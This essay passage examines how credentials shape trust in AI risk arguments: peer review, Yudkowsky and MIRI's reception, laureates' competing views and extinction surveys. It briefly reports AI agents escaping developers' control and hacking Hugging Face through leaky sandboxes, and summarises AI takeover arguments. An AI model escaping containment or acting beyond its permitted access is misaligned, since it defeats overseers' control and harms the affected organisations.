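Referees often disagree. Two NeurIPS committees independently judged 166 papers in 2014 and disagreed on 43 of them (about 26 per cent). Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 36 per cent. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* reports that two committees disagreed on 23 per cent in 2021. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* estimates that, after adjusting for harsh and generous markers, about half of the variation in a referee's score comes from opinions that other referees do not share. The reliability of one referee's score is therefore about 0.5, the value used in the earlier examples of Kelley's formula.

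The formula shows roughly what Smith's and Inoua's referees would have had to believe about the two authors. Suppose, as before, that quality and error both have a standard deviation of 10 points. If each referee gives half the weight to her own score and half to the author's usual standard, their estimates will vary by about 5 points from one referee to another. For the rejection rate to fall from 65 to 23 per cent, the average estimate must rise by about 1.15 times that, or 5.7 points. Because the author's usual standard gets only half the weight, the referees must have expected Smith's papers to be about 11.5 points better than Inoua's.

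It is plausible that a Nobel laureate's papers are better than a beginner's by slightly more than one standard deviation. But the comparison should include only the papers each man would send to this journal, and a laureate may send his best work elsewhere. Referees who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the figures and tables were appropriate. It is much harder to justify relying on an author's reputation to judge a table that referees can see for themselves. This looks more like a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person influences how people judge everything that person does.

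A similar calculation for ICLR 2026 is inconclusive. A careful referee who does not know the author should move her rating towards the average for all papers. With a reliability of 0.5, her ratings would then show only half the real difference in quality between papers from strong and weak institutions. If she knows the institution, she should move her rating towards that institution's average instead, and on average her ratings will show the whole difference. The slope should therefore double, from 0.050 to 0.100.

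The actual slope for open papers was 0.071. If every referee of an open paper knew who the authors were, they gave the names less weight than the formula allows. But if only a fifth knew and the rest behaved like referees of blind papers, the slope for those who knew must have been about 0.155, which is steeper than the formula allows. If about 42 per cent knew, their slope equals the one the formula allows. The answer also depends on how referees use the scale. If they report their raw impressions without moving them towards any average, learning the institution gives them no good reason to make the slope steeper.

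*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examines how ICLR's area chairs, who are senior reviewers, decide whether to accept a paper when the referees' scores do not settle the matter. Among 10,416 borderline papers from 2019 to 2025, area chairs were slightly less likely to accept papers with no author from a top-25 institution than other papers with the same scores. The gap was 0.5 percentage points in one part of the data and 1.6 in the other. It was 3.4 points for papers with a preprint and 0.2 for papers without one.

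A stricter statistical test could not distinguish the overall gap from chance in the data up to 2025, but the 2.8-point gap in the 2026 submissions passed that test. This supports Zhao and colleagues' finding but does not independently confirm it, because both studies use the ICLR 2026 papers and neither assigned preprints at random.

Accepted papers from less prestigious institutions went on to get fewer citations than equally scored papers from top institutions, and the rejected ones did no better than other rejected papers. If area chairs had been demanding more from less prestigious authors, the accepted papers should have been unusually good. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore found no evidence of a higher bar. They suggest that area chairs may be using the institution as a fairly accurate guide to quality, which double-blind rules are meant to prevent even when the guide is accurate.

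This is a useful check, but citations are a poor way to rule out favouritism because an institution's fame also attracts citations. Papers from less prestigious places could have been better and still have received fewer citations. The test would probably detect a much higher bar for these papers, but it could miss a slightly higher one.

There is good evidence that names affect referees' judgments, but much weaker evidence that they affect them more than they should. The best of that weaker evidence comes from the ratings of Smith's figures and tables. None of these studies shows that a particular referee was prejudiced, because nobody gave the referees new evidence about the paper to see whether they would change their minds. For most authors whose papers are near the borderline, which referees they happen to get probably matters more than where they work.

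### Anonymous review as a remedy

Sun and colleagues found no sign that ICLR chose worse papers when it hid authors' names, even though referees had less information. The papers it rejected in 2018, when names were hidden, had fewer citations two years later than those it rejected in 2017, although referees had ranked the two groups about equally high. Referees may have been better at recognising weak papers when they couldn't see names. Alternatively, as Sun and colleagues mention, they may have been harsher on novel work, which often takes longer to attract citations.

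In theoretical computer science, where referees traditionally see the authors' names, some people argue that a good track record gives them confidence in a proof that is hard to check. That is reasonable if nobody has time to check the proof properly. But relying on track records would not have helped Heegner, who was unknown to most mathematicians and whose proof was hard to check. A more practical objection to hiding names is that it makes referees' conflicts of interest harder to notice.

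Shah studied a compromise between hiding and showing authors' names at ITCS 2023, a theoretical computer science conference. Referees wrote their reviews without seeing the names, then learned who the authors were and could revise. They changed the overall score in only 32 of the 451 reviews he could analyse, and the changes had almost no correlation with the rank of the authors' institutions (0.019, p = 0.72). This is only weak evidence that referees do not care about names, since few people like to revise a verdict they have just written down, and these referees knew that somebody would analyse the changes. But that reluctance helps a conference that wants to limit the effect of names, and the organisers could still use the names to look for conflicts of interest.

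Hiding names also takes work. IOP Publishing found that about half of the papers sent to its journals that require anonymity still contained something that identified the authors. It estimated that enforcing the rule everywhere would take 1,878 hours of editorial time a year. Voluntary anonymity takes almost no work, but if only unknown authors choose it, referees can guess that an anonymous paper comes from one of them. At IOP, however, 19 per cent of the most cited authors also removed their names during the study.

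Even perfect anonymity would not give everyone an equal chance of success. In *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications*, a study of an award for young scientists, hiding applicants' institutions reduced the advantage of those from prestigious institutions but did not remove it. Some of these applicants may have been better scientists, while others may have had better equipment or more help with their applications, and a referee who sees only the application cannot distinguish between these explanations.

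The aide could try the ITCS procedure on a small scale. She could send the researcher she trusts one essay by the professor and one by the self-taught man, with the names removed, and ask for a written opinion of each. Then she could reveal who wrote them and ask whether either opinion should change. If the researcher then thought less of the self-taught man's essay, the aide could ask what the researcher had learned from his lack of a degree that the essay didn't already show. The researcher might have a good answer, such as a reason to doubt that the man had reported all his experiments.

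## How self-taught and non-academic AI risk researchers have been received

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the best-known AI risk researcher without credentials. He has published a great deal, and many critics have explained in print why they doubt him. Some object to his lack of academic training, others to his arguments, past predictions or writing style.

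Much of the recent criticism concerns *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. They argue that an AI much smarter than humanity would kill everyone if a company built it with anything like today's methods. They also rely on other people's credentials, since the book's website carries praise from Max Tegmark, a physics professor at MIT, and Ben Bernanke, a Nobel laureate. Bernanke won his prize for research on banks, so by Ballantyne's standard it is poor evidence that he can judge a book about superintelligence.

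### What critics object to

In *More Was Possible*, Collier shares the worry about superintelligent AI but thinks the book makes a poor case for it. She says its conclusions depend on a fast takeoff, in which AI goes very quickly from less capable than people to far more capable. The book gives this premise two sentences. If progress is gradual, researchers can learn from their mistakes with weaker systems. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. Collier also calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence", pointing out that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusions in 2008, when he expected programmers to write an AI's code by hand, and that learning how developers really build AI has not changed them.

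In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) says the book does not establish how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could defeat humanity, or what people will do before such an AI exists. He finds the book's story of an AI takeover implausible, partly because the developers in it do no real safety testing on a system that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The leading companies do test their models, though imperfectly, so he seems right about that detail.

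In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that AI safety has Yudkowsky as its central figure but lacks a central argument for critics to answer. They published it on the website of Mechanize and describe their work as something their critics think will destroy the world, so they have an obvious interest in the question. But a reader can check all of these objections against the book without knowing where Yudkowsky went to school or where his critics work.

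Other critics look at Yudkowsky's record of predictions, which Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, calls "at best fairly mixed". In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably by 2010. In a 2008 debate he imagined a few programmers making a sudden breakthrough with little computing power, but progress since then has needed enormous amounts of it. Garfinkel concludes that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about AI risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time.

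Garfinkel says that he cherry-picked these examples, which makes them much weaker evidence. Someone who made 60 bold predictions and got 80 per cent of them right would still have 12 failures for a critic to choose from. Garfinkel reasonably replies that few people spend their early twenties trying to stop a new technology from killing everyone within a decade, and that Yudkowsky is now making a very similar prediction about AI. Still, a proper test would include the predictions Yudkowsky got right, such as his prediction that AI would become extremely important.

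Several people replied on the forum that Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. They thought Yudkowsky's main contribution was noticing important questions before almost anybody else, and that a person who does this will inevitably make some bad predictions. One of them suggested correcting for his overconfidence but still giving his ideas a lot of weight. This works well for someone deciding what to read, but a funder also needs probability estimates. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky told a journalist that the journalist had a 99.5 per cent chance of dying because of AI. If humanity's chance of extinction from AI is that high, preventing an extinction from some other cause would make a lasting difference in only one possible future in 200. If the chance is 50 per cent, it would make a lasting difference in half of possible futures, so the same work would be a hundred times more valuable.

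Reviewers also dislike how he writes. Transformer's *Book Review* accepts many of the book's points but finds the prose "unbearably smug and self-satisfied", and says that its stylistic choices "do not project competence". The Spectator's *The end is nigh* mentions his Harry Potter fan fiction, adds "yes, really", and lists some disreputable people it inspired. Kraus notes that the *New York Times* has called him "AI's prophet of doom". These descriptions may well make readers less likely to believe him, but they are very weak evidence about superintelligence. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* takes a better approach, saying that "the only question that matters" is whether the book is correct.

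Collier, Kraus and Transformer never mention that Yudkowsky has no degree. His education may have affected their opinions anyway, but they gave reasons that other people can check. Only critics who complain about missing degrees or missing peer review are using credentials as a proxy for competence, and some of them have a good point.

### When it is fair to ask for peer review

In one online argument, a critic said that Yudkowsky's ideas, and to a lesser degree Nick Bostrom's, had not received enough academic peer review for such far-reaching claims. He added that both men had narrow, informal training in AI. Bostrom worked at Oxford, so the critic was not judging people only by whether they held a university post.

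It seems fair to ask for peer review when a claim could affect everybody and few people can check it. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international authority to monitor anyone with more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. A legislator considering that proposal should want to know whether people who understand AI have checked the reasoning for mistakes, just as she should with a proposal from a Berkeley professor.

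The request is unfair if the person making it would ignore a favourable review or treats the lack of one as proof that the work is bad. It can also be impossible to satisfy. Some AI safety researchers argue that no existing journal or department specialises in the problems they consider most important, so academics cannot reliably judge progress on them. They may be right, but phrenologists could have made the same argument about anatomists. The best response is to ask the closest available experts, as one of MIRI's funders did in 2016.

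### Open Philanthropy's reviews of MIRI's papers

Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, was considering a grant to MIRI but found its research hard to assess. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, preferably by newer staff. Four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, reviewed the papers, as did seven computer science professors and one graduate student from outside the organisation. An Open Philanthropy staff member also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plans.

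| Subject of the work | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|
| Software that can reason about proofs concerning its own successors | Technically impressive |
| A probabilistic approach to approximate answers | Very mixed reviews |
| Probabilities for mathematical statements that nobody has proved | Clearly written, but not an important result |
| Learning from feedback that may arrive very late | Not an important result |
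| "Logical induction", which grew out of the previous two | No outside review in 2016 |

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gives the reviewers' reasons. The professor who read the paper on self-checking software thought only "about 20 people in the world" had the background to start such a project immediately, and called the paper exceptionally well written.

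The third paper in the table addressed a gap in probability theory. If you have not calculated a distant digit of π, it seems sensible to give it about a one in ten chance of being 7. But the digit is already fixed, so under the standard theory the probability must be 0 or 1. The paper proposed rules for handling such cases and an algorithm that followed them. A reviewer objected that the algorithm was impossibly slow and that its guarantees applied only in the very long run, so it would not help anyone who had to make a decision soon. He thought MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities".

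That remark sounds like a judgement about outsiders, and the reviewer admitted he had not looked carefully at MIRI's other papers. But he had already given five technical objections to this one, which would apply equally to a professor's paper. The praise for the self-checking software also suggests that the reviewers were not determined to reject everything from MIRI.

Open Philanthropy described the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from the paper on self-checking software. It compared the total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. Its advisers also doubted that the research would do much to make AI safer, especially if developers built advanced AI with deep learning within 20 years. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000. It did so partly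 to recognize that MIRI had described the problem of giving AI the right goals as early as 2001, when hardly anybody else was writing about it.

The reviewers were mostly judging MIRI, not Yudkowsky, who wrote none of the four papers. MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" but the criticisms reasonable. Soares had expected negative reviews, and gave only an 8 per cent chance that outside reviewers would think the paper on delayed feedback was good by itself. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016), he agrees that neither that paper nor the one on unproved statements is especially compelling alone. He says MIRI looks for "low-hanging fruit on strange branches", meaning problems that may be easy but do not suit the usual methods. He replies to the criticism that the algorithm is slow by saying that earlier ideal methods could not run on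 any computer, so a slow one is progress.

MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had much more time to discuss the work. If that was true, the negative reviews were almost no evidence about its progress, because they were about equally likely either way. But a group doing poor research could make the same prediction, so MIRI needed to say what kind of review would count as evidence. It partly did so by pointing to logical induction as its more important result.

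A year later, a machine learning researcher gave logical induction a very positive review. Open Philanthropy (2017) then gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It still doubted the value of MIRI's research but now thought there was a much stronger case that the work might be extremely valuable. By Allport's test, Open Philanthropy was not prejudiced, because it raised its low opinion of MIRI's work when it got new evidence.

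Open Philanthropy still gave weight to credentials, trusting the enthusiastic review of logical induction partly because the machine learning community regarded the reviewer as outstanding. This was reasonable, because Open Philanthropy could not judge the mathematics on its own and needed to know whether the reviewer could. But one enthusiastic review is limited evidence. If each of a dozen reviewers independently had a 10 per cent chance of loving a mediocre result, there would be a 72 per cent chance that at least one of them would love it. It would have been more convincing if several equally good researchers had reviewed logical induction and most of them had liked it.

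### A referee's report on functional decision theory

Yudkowsky has also submitted his own work to academics. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a new account of rational choice. Under the usual theory, causal decision theory, you choose the action with the best expected consequences. Under functional decision theory, you choose the best output for your decision-making process, counting the effects on everyone who predicts that output.

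Suppose a blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, and you can save yourself from ruin by paying him $1 once. Under causal decision theory, you should pay because he is already threatening you, while under functional decision theory you should refuse because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory for a journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He calls the theory's advice about blackmail insane, but admits that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts. He did not hold his disagreement against the paper, since few of the published papers he reads convince him. He recommended that the journal let Yudkowsky and Soares resubmit after major revisions. The editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one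 round of revisions and still had serious problems.

Schwarz thought the paper made a significant point but was unclear and did not support its main claims well. For example, the theory requires an agent to suppose that a mathematical function gives an answer it does not give. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement, so on this supposition a box could be both empty and full of money. Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to avoid this, though they acknowledge it is an open problem. Schwarz also complained that they ignored most versions of the theories they attacked and did not mention two earlier, very similar proposals by David Gauthier and Justin Fisher.

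Schwarz says the journal rejected the paper "not because Yudkowsky and Soares are outsiders" but mainly because it was not clear and accurate enough. People do not always know their own motives, so his statement does not settle whether their being outsiders played a part. But readers can check his reasons. Anyone can search the paper for Gauthier's name, and even a philosopher who disliked Schwarz could see whether he was right about the mathematics.

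The result was also less of a failure than it sounds. The best philosophy journals accept fewer than 5 per cent of submissions, and a forum member with a doctorate in philosophy called it exceptional for two people with no formal training in the subject to get as far as they did. Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein later defended the theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most respected journals in the field. Publication there does not make the theory right, and *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues against it on its merits, while noting that academic decision theorists had said very little about it in public.

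A doctoral supervisor would probably have caught several of the faults Schwarz found, such as not citing similar theories. Open Philanthropy's advisers similarly said that a graduate student with a supervisor would get much more done than one without. A missing doctorate was therefore some evidence about what reviewers would find in these papers, but once they had read them, it gave them little further reason to think the papers were bad. Both sets of reviews suggest that self-taught researchers may be held back less by a lack of ability than by a lack of well-informed people to criticise their drafts.

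### Researchers who rose without doctorates

Chris Olah, one of the people who reviewed MIRI's papers, left university without a degree. He worked at Google Brain and OpenAI, co-founded Anthropic, and is a leading figure in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Alec Radford, who has no doctorate, was lead author on the papers that introduced OpenAI's first two GPT models, the forerunners of ChatGPT.

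The careers of Olah and Radford show that machine learning does not shut out everyone without a doctorate. It probably helped that others could quickly see that their work was good. Olah published pictures of the patterns that parts of a network respond to, and Radford's models did well on tests that other researchers already used. Yudkowsky's main claim is about an AI that does not exist yet, so he cannot demonstrate it in the same way.

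Olah and Radford also worked at famous laboratories, which gave them standing as well as colleagues and computers. It is hard to know how far they would have got by publishing the same ideas from home. Two successes are also weak evidence of how common such careers are, since researchers whom nobody noticed do not appear on lists of successful people without doctorates. Olah and Radford may even have had to do better work than people with doctorates to get the same recognition.

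### Informal credentials within AI safety

People in AI safety often judge one another by things other than degrees, such as fellowships, grants and reputation on forums like LessWrong. These work much like credentials, because they show what others thought of a researcher. They may be better evidence than a degree in a young field, since the people awarding them have usually looked at work on the relevant subject. But they can also make it harder for outsiders to be heard.

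Grants are easy to misread. Open Philanthropy limited its first grant to MIRI partly because it feared that a larger one would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended. Its second grant, of $3.75 million, was more than seven times as large, although it remained sceptical of MIRI's research. Someone who knew only the amount would probably conclude that experts thought highly of the work. If another funder, like Goldman's disciple, then gave money just because Open Philanthropy had, a third might mistakenly count the two grants as independent evidence.

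Funders may also reward people for agreeing with them. Open Philanthropy listed among the points in MIRI's favour that MIRI closely shared its values, especially on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. It is sensible for a charity to fund people who share its aims, but a grant given partly for this reason is weaker evidence of competence, and an equally able researcher with different values would find it harder to get.

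Reputation on a forum has a similar problem. Readers vote on posts they have read, which is an advantage over a diploma, but most voters chose to join that forum. A security engineer with 20 years of experience who has never posted on LessWrong has no reputation there. Newcomers may also trust a well-known writer because everyone else seems to. Garfinkel worried that new members of the community were giving Yudkowsky's opinions too much weight for this reason, and had heard some stories that bothered him.

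Fellowships do not always help people without formal credentials either. At least one in the field funds only people with a place on a PhD programme and a supervisor there, so someone like the young Yudkowsky could not have got it. It might still be a good use of money if supervisors help people as much as Open Philanthropy's advisers thought.

None of this proves that AI safety funders or forums misjudge outsiders more than universities do. A funder could test whether it misjudges them by removing names, fellowships and past grants from a sample of applications and asking researchers from inside and outside the field to rate them. If people without the usual connections did much better when anonymous, their lack of connections was probably costing them funding they deserved.

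### Evidence of a credibility deficit

Many people do not believe Yudkowsky, but that alone does not show that he suffers a credibility deficit, because someone who thinks the book's arguments are weak has a reason to doubt its conclusion whoever wrote it.

Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem of AI's goals, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. Researchers who avoid a good question because of who else is asking it are making a mistake, and others with the same question may suffer for it. But Open Philanthropy was reporting its impression from dealing with the field. It gave no figures, and it blamed MIRI's behaviour rather than its staff's lack of degrees.

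Some people also appear to find Yudkowsky very credible. According to Transformer, Greg Brockman read his work avidly before co-founding OpenAI, and Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to their first major investor. So he may have had a credibility excess among founders of AI companies and a deficit among professors. Averaging the two would be misleading because the errors would not cancel out.

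The experiments by Kuppens and colleagues on education and by Huber and colleagues on authors' names give only indirect support for a credibility deficit. Kuppens and colleagues measured dislike rather than disbelief, and the little-known author in the Huber study had an academic post.

The reviews of MIRI's papers are more direct evidence, but they cannot isolate the effect of a missing degree either, because nobody reviewed the same papers under a professor's name. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these subjects longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better than the others, but he had also worked with MIRI before, which could have made him too generous.

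In a better test, researchers would give academics an unfamiliar essay on AI risk and tell them, at random, that its author was a professor or was self-taught. The two groups might reasonably start with different opinions of the author. The researchers could then show everyone the same independent assessment, in which experts found the argument sound. If the gap between the groups hardly shrank, that would be much better evidence of a credibility deficit than hostile book reviews.

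## What academic honours lend to sceptics of AI risk

People who think the danger from AI is imaginary often have much better credentials than Yudkowsky. Suppose a lobbyist tells the aide to leave the self-taught man out of her briefing, because a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, isn't worried. His argument is roughly this:

1. An AI scientist with a major prize says that the risk of AI causing human extinction is negligible.
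2. The prize is good evidence that the scientist is competent on this question.
3. So the risk is probably negligible.

Arguments of this form are often good, but their strength depends on whether the expert's prize and experience are relevant to the question. If a prize-winning volcanologist says that a mountain will not erupt this year, the people living below it should probably stay at home, because volcanologists win prizes for understanding volcanoes and have seen many eruptions.

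### Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng

The lobbyist is probably thinking of Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. (He used the words "zero concerns" about the recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, not about extinction.) So he holds the opinion that the argument relies on.

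In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, 박 (2026) reports some reasons LeCun gave in Seoul in October 2026. He said that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces what people already know. He expects progress to be gradual and spread over many areas, so that no superhuman AI will suddenly appear. He also said that developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft if there are proper safety standards.

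LeCun's prize supports what he says about current systems, but by Ballantyne's standard he is trespassing if he is confident that companies will adopt proper safety standards. His own remarks also give some reason to doubt that they will. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, LeCun told Forlini that the sandboxes meant to confine the agents were "leaky and horribly designed". He thinks many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, those labs do not yet meet the condition he set in Seoul.

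Andrew Ng's authority comes less from prizes than from helping to start Google Brain, an influential research group, and the online education company Coursera. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying in September 2026 that such warnings are "much more science fiction than science". In 2023 he told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century. Building neural networks does not teach anyone to distinguish a risk that small from a risk of one in 10,000.

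Ng also thinks that AI companies encourage these fears to get publicity and rules that would keep out new competitors. This is a good reason to discount what a company's chief executive says, but it explains Bengio's opinion less well, since he is a university professor. LeCun and Ng have their own interests, since both run AI businesses that strict regulation could hurt. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in his newsletter The Batch, Ng lists motives for scaremongering but sensibly admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and writes that arguments about substance "ultimately carry the most weight". The lobbyist should therefore have brought the aide Ng's arguments instead of his CV.

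### The same argument with Hinton and Bengio

An activist could visit the aide the next day and use the same argument to reach the opposite conclusion. Hinton has the same Turing Award as LeCun, and also a Nobel Prize in Physics. He told the BBC that a 10 per cent risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Bengio is the most cited living scientist in any field, according to CBS News's *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026). BetaKit's *Are AI labs "gambling with our lives"?* quotes him as saying that it is "not too late" to take a safer path.

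Anyone who accepts the argument from LeCun's prize must also accept it from Hinton's, which leads to the opposite conclusion. Suppose that a Turing Award winner has a 60 per cent chance of being right about whether the risk is serious, whatever the truth is. A warning then multiplies the odds that the risk is serious by 60/40, or 1.5, and a dismissal multiplies them by 40/60, or two thirds. If the aide starts at 50 per cent, LeCun's dismissal lowers her estimate to 40 and Hinton's warning raises it back to 50, because 1.5 × 2/3 = 1.

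Counting Bengio would raise her estimate to 60 per cent if his opinion were independent of Hinton's. It probably isn't fully independent, since the two have known each other's work for decades, so the figure in this example is between 50 and 60. If she counts Ng's standing as equal to a prize and adds him on LeCun's side, her estimate is 50 or slightly below. These calculations don't merit much space in a briefing.

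The disagreement also counts against treating the prize as evidence of competence on this question. Three men won it in the same year for closely related work, and they cannot all be right about how large the risk is. If winning the prize were a reliable sign that someone could judge the risk, their views should have been closer.

### Why it matters who chooses the quotation

The lobbyist did not pick LeCun at random. Suppose 50 AI scientists are famous enough to quote. If only 10 per cent of such scientists think the risk is negligible, there is still a 99.5 per cent chance that at least one of the 50 does. If half of them think so, it is practically certain. The lobbyist could have found his quotation in either case, so finding one has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1. The same goes for the activist and Hinton.

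A journalist who quotes one laureate from each side avoids taking sides, but her readers may conclude that the field is evenly split, whether the real split is 50–50 or 90–10. Scientists' fame also depends partly on reporters, who prefer striking opinions and will seldom call someone who thinks the risk is about 2 per cent and isn't sure what to do about it.

Asking everyone who is qualified, or a random sample of them, is better because then nobody chooses the speakers for their conclusions. But if the people asked all lack the same knowledge, such as how governments behave, a thousand of them may make the same mistake. In an extreme example, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the question in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The models had trained on much of the same text, so their answers are nothing like 241 independent opinions.

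### What AI researchers say about extinction

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the best-known survey of this kind in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. Each participant answered one of the first three questions in this table, chosen at random, and nearly all answered the last.

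| Chance of | Answers | Median | Share who said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing such an outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

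The wording of the questions made some difference, and two of the medians were inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the median was 10 per cent for the first and 5 per cent for the second. The answers themselves differed only slightly. The share of people who said 10 per cent or more was 51 per cent on the first question and 47 per cent on the second, a gap that could easily be chance with samples of this size. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, that small shift past the halfway mark was enough to double the median.

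Wording mattered far more when Grace and colleagues asked when AI would outperform people at every task. Researchers who had to name the year by which this had a 50 per cent chance of happening implied a wait of 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for particular years implied 34. People whose answers vary this much with the wording probably don't have a worked-out forecast, and the 5 per cent deserves similar caution. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of the extinction question. Someone who has never thought about extinction may write 5 per cent to mean "very unlikely", when one in 10,000 would be closer to what they believe.

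The response rate was about 15 per cent, so worried researchers might have been keener to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's lead author, gives several reasons to think that this had little effect. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, participants received payment, and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else, 5 per cent. (Field found less concern among people who knew less about AI safety, but he measured something different.)

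These are good answers, but they come from somebody with a stake in the survey, and they can't rule out every difference between those who replied and those who didn't. Yet even if every researcher who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero, about 7 per cent of those contacted would still put it at 10 per cent or more. So cranks and outsiders are not the only people who take the risk seriously.

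The field does not agree with Hinton either. On the last question in the table, 42 per cent of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5 per cent chance. 55 per cent said that people's concerns about future AI come to a large extent or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Senior and junior researchers thought extremely bad outcomes about equally likely, which is a difficulty for the view that the most distinguished researchers know better.

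A more optimistic survey from University College London can be reconciled with these results. Of its 4,260 respondents, who answered in the summer of 2024, 54 per cent saw more benefits than risks in AI and only 9 per cent saw more risks than benefits (Tech Brew, 2025). The survey team's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Responsible AI UK) says the survey "suggests not", but the survey asked what worried people most. A researcher can worry most about misinformation, expect AI to do more good than harm, and still think there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 48 per cent of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. The London survey also had a response rate of only 4 per cent, according to AI Impacts.

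Opinion may have moved since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35 per cent said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39 per cent said faster progress would. The questions differ too much to measure the change. Support for a slowdown is also not an estimate of extinction risk, for which the 2023 figures are still the usual reference. Kauk compared AI models with those figures in November 2026.

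### Sceptical arguments that a reader can judge

The aide should put the survey in her briefing and leave the laureates out. She should also include the best case for scepticism, which doesn't depend on a prize. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make such a case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because after a method is invented, companies have to build products, and people and institutions have to reorganise their work around them. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories, which took about 40 years.

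Narayanan and Kapoor think this slowness also protects people. A company will usually want to see an AI system do well at less important decisions before letting it make important ones, so a badly flawed system should fail while the stakes are still low. They would rather strengthen defences such as monitoring and cybersecurity than try to stop AI from spreading.

Someone with no training in machine learning can check much of this. The aide can look up how long hospitals took to adopt earlier software and ask whether companies test AI systems on small tasks before trusting them with large ones. The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for that part of the argument, since nobody had decided to trust those agents with anything of the kind. But it was the sort of failure that Narayanan and Kapoor would expect better security to prevent, and people survived it and learned from it.

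The risk depends a good deal on how fast AI progresses, and sceptics and worriers agree about this more than their quotations suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports expert forecasts that a deadly AI catastrophe is about five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. Both optimists and pessimists said that fast progress leaves less time to adapt. So if LeCun is right that progress will be gradual, that is a reason for optimism, though not a conclusive one. Paul Christiano, the adviser who was most hopeful about MIRI's papers, had long expected a fairly gradual takeoff and thought that people would make AI safe. Semafor reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon.

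Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, also argues without relying on anyone's honours. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could soon kill everyone. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the prediction but defends Coxon against people who called him an entry-level employee. He says that Coxon can report what people at the labs think, that some of Coxon's other claims fall outside his expertise, and that the media too rarely make this distinction. A reporter could also distinguish between what LeCun and Hinton say within their expertise and what they say outside it.

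### Whether honours change what the public believes

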